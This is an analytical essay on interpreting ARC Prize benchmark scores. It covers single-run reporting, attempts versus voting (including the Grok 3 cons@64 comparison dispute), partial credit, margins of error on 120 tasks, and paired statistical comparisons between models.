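A weakness of ARC Prize's reporting is that each score comes from a single run. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which is a good reason not to repeat expensive runs. (The cap appears to have exceptions, since ARC Prize reports spending $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.) But cost can't be the reason for running cheap models only once. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a July 2026 test of a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at four cents a task. At that price, a full run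 on 120 tasks costs about $5.

Keeping the tasks secret is a better reason, because the foundation sends hidden tasks to outside companies whenever it tests a commercial model, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time. This applies less to DeepSeek's model, which the foundation could run on its own machines because DeepSeek has released the weights.

One of the policy's checks also seems too strict for a single run. When an outside team asks the foundation to verify an ARC-AGI-2 score, the results on the public and hidden tasks must be within three percentage points of each other. If a system would solve half of all such tasks, and each set were a random sample of 120, the two scores would differ by more than three points almost two times in three, even without cheating or memorisation. Matching the two sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but probably not enough to make three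 points a safe margin.

The leaderboard's notes describe results for ordinary language models as "single-shot inference". In context, this means that the models answer without extended reasoning, but a reader could easily think it means that the models get one attempt.

ARC Prize already labels ARC-AGI-3 scores by a test condition that affects them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official software discarded its model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize now tests models both with its standard software and with software that uses the provider's own memory features, and labels the two scores separately.

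Scores should be labelled with the software used, because it can change which model comes first. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard software, but GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7% with the providers' features. Companies have an incentive to quote the better figure, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the higher of its two scores. The number of attempts should also be labelled, since it can change the order too. The Mamba-2 hybrid was slightly behind the Tiny Recursive Model on pass@1 but two points ahead on pass@2.

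When a company compares its model with rivals, it often has to use scores that other people measured under other conditions. In its August 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6, xAI used "the best of self-reported or publicly available results" for each rival, according to a footnote quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* (2026). This is generous to the rivals, which had most of the top scores in the table. But the columns may not be comparable, because one rival's best score may come from a single attempt and another's from a vote over many.

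### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI had been less careful 18 months earlier. In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that its new model had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, the mathematics exam. The company said that this was at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The label is short for "consensus at 64" and means that the model answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer.

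The rival scores in the comparison came from single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures on both bases:

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini's single-attempt score with a vote but scored below it with one attempt each. Geeky Gadgets reported that OpenAI's Boris Power accused xAI of manipulating the evaluation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company had only copied OpenAI's practice.

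Data Phoenix found this defence weak. OpenAI had mixed the two kinds of score in one chart, but it gave the 64 samples to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat o1 with only one. This made OpenAI's claim harder to establish, whereas xAI's comparison made its own claim easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, similarly wrote in *Grok Grok* that the light blue area of xAI's charts, which showed the extra score from voting, was not a fair comparison, though he added that "It's not lying".

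xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 by taking the most common answer from 64 samples. This was a legitimate result, because a vote doesn't use the answer key and a user willing to pay for 64 samples could get the same accuracy. (Pass@64 does need the answer key, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 samples is correct.) The mistake was to compare this score with another system's single-sample score as if the difference came from the models. Critics could correct the comparison quickly because xAI had named the method in its announcement and published the single-attempt scores as well.

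Voting reversed the order of two xAI models. Grok 3 mini was almost five points ahead of Grok 3 with one attempt but 2.5 points behind with voting. However, the exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and none of these gaps exceeds about five problems.

Some participants in the argument objected that a comparison is fair only if it also accounts for how much computing each model uses. This applies to single-attempt scores too, since one model may reason for much longer than another before giving its one answer.

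### A list for reporting

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret an ARC score. The last column gives them for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which scored 61.4% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks at its highest reasoning level.

| Item | Reason to report it | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | More attempts can only raise the score | 2 per test input |
| Samples generated | Two submitted outputs may come from thousands | 1 per attempt, as far as a tester can see |
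| Selection method | Voting or checking can add more than a second attempt | None before submission |
| Feedback | Knowing that the first answer was wrong makes the second better | None |
| Unit of scoring | Credit for whole tasks gives a lower score | Share of each task's test inputs, averaged over tasks |
| pass@1 beside pass@k | Shows how much the extra attempts added | Unpublished; between about 38% and 61% |
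| Cost | Extra samples cost money | $0.04 per task |
| Uncertainty | A small test gives a rough estimate | About 9 points either way |

The foundation reports the cost on the results page. The other entries come from the foundation's policy and code, or from calculation. The pass@1 range again assumes that attempts are independent.

ARC Prize must have given partial credit on some tasks. At its lowest reasoning level, the same DeepSeek model scored 46.0% on 120 tasks, which is equivalent to 55.2 tasks. If only whole tasks earned credit, that would be a whole number.

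Contest scores are more revealing because they have two decimal places. The winning 91.25% corresponds to 109½ tasks, the previous year's 24.03% to 28⅚, and Frieder's 87.22%, from the contest's public leaderboard, to 104⅔. One would expect such fractions if every task had equal weight and its score were the share of its test inputs solved, since most tasks have one, two or three. The written rules instead describe an average over all test outputs, which would give a task with two inputs twice the weight of a task with one. But under that rule, no total between 120 and 200 test inputs could produce both 91.25% and 24.03%.

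The difference between these two averages is small and unlikely to mislead anyone, but readers shouldn't have to infer the scoring rule from the decimals.

### The margin of error on 120 tasks

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a system would do on tasks of the same kind, including ones that the designers didn't write. If a system's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ tasks, the standard error is

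$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and a margin of error of 8.9 points. With the same number of tasks, a score of 95.8% has a margin of error of 3.6 points.

This simple interval works poorly near 100% because it extends equally far above and below the score, even though the true rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 90.6% to 98.2% for a system that solves 115 of 120 tasks. GPT-6.2's true success rate could therefore be five points below its score, but not much more than two points above it.

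The right $n$ is the number of tasks, not test inputs, because two inputs from the same task depend on the same rule, so the second adds little information. ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set has 172 test inputs, and using that number would shrink the margin at a 50% score from 8.9 points to 7.5.

This margin comes from having only 120 tasks, so running the model again on the same tasks wouldn't reduce it. Extra runs would reduce a different uncertainty, the variation between runs, such as the 3.6-point difference between Beger and colleagues' two runs of GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1.

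### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Checking whether intervals overlap is too pessimistic a way to compare two systems that took the same tasks. Much of the uncertainty comes from whether the test happened to contain easy or hard tasks, and that affects both systems equally. The margins here are so wide that this check makes most models near the top of the table look indistinguishable. For example, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by two points on ARC-AGI-2, but each score is well inside the other's interval.

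A paired comparison removes this shared luck by ignoring the tasks on which the systems agree. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only system A solved and $c$ the number that only system B solved. The difference in their scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

ARC Prize lists which public ARC-AGI-2 tasks DeepSeek's model passed at each reasoning level, so anyone can compare the levels task by task. On the first 30 tasks in the list, the highest level passed 18 and the lowest passed 11, a difference of 23 points. The highest level passed every task that the lowest did, plus seven more. When the scores are paired by task, the margin of error on the difference is 15 points, so the interval excludes zero. If they are treated as separate samples, the margin is 25 points and the difference could be chance.

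A sign test leads to the same conclusion. If the two levels were equally good, each task on which they disagreed would be like a coin toss. Seven tosses would all go the same way only 1.6% of the time.

The highest and middle reasoning levels each passed 18 of the 30 tasks, including three that the other failed, so they disagreed on a fifth of the tasks. On the hidden tasks, the highest level scored 61.4% and the middle one 56.0%. If they disagree on a fifth of the hidden tasks too, the 5.4-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is weak evidence that the extra reasoning helped. Checking this would require task-by-task results for the hidden set, from which the foundation could publish the two counts, $b$ and $c$, for any pair of models without identifying any task.

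The sign test also gives a minimum size for a convincing lead. If two equally good systems disagree on five tasks, all five will favour the same system 6% of the time. With six tasks, this happens 3% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, a system therefore has to lead by at least six tasks, or five percentage points on a 120-task test. This assumes one run of each system and no partial credit.

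GPT-6.2 is within that distance of the maximum score. If the 4.2% it missed is five whole tasks, even a perfect score would not be significantly better. ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the best models. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the same score, 98.5%, on the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that they all fail the same one or two tasks, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the tasks have more than two reasonable answers. If so, these models have already reached the effective maximum score.

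### When the numbers of attempts differ

Scores from unequal numbers of attempts can still be compared when the system with fewer attempts scores higher. If one system scores higher with one attempt than another does with two, it would also score higher if both had one attempt or both had two, because an extra attempt can't lower a score. OpenAI used much the same reasoning to compare o3-mini with o1, though with a vote in place of a second attempt.

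If each system submits the answer more likely to be correct first, a second attempt can at most double its score. A system whose two-attempt score is more than twice its rival's single-attempt score is therefore better whether both get one attempt or two. If its score is higher than the rival's but no more than twice as high, the two scores aren't enough to tell which system is better. For example, if system A scores 50% with one attempt and system B scores 70% with two, B's single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 70%, so either might be ahead.

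If one system's pass@2 score is more than double another's, it must also score higher with one attempt. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%, both with two attempts. With one attempt, GPT-6.2 would get at least 47.9%, which is more than the 42.4% Qwen could get at most.

Voting has no such limit and can turn a low success rate on an input into near-certain success or certain failure. Readers therefore need the samples themselves to reconcile a voted score with a single-sample score. In the Grok 3 dispute, critics could make a fair comparison only because xAI had also published its single-attempt results.

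The scores also can't show whether the best contest entry is as good as the best commercial model. The contest entry's 91.25% and GPT-6.2's 95.8% both allow two attempts, but they come from different hidden tasks, so a paired comparison isn't possible. Treated as separate samples, the scores differ by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about six. The computing budgets also differ. ARC Prize puts the limit for contest entries at $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each, and they run without internet access.

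Frieder's 87.22% is the score of a highest-scoring submission, which complicates comparing it with GPT-6.2's score, even though the contest's public leaderboard uses the same hidden tasks as the tests of commercial models. Choosing the best of many runs is another way of using the answer key to select a result. If a team's scores vary by about two points from run to run, the best of 20 submissions will on average be almost four points above the typical one. Correcting for this would require the scores of all the submissions. The contest avoids the problem by deciding prizes on a different set of tasks, for which teams see no scores until the end.
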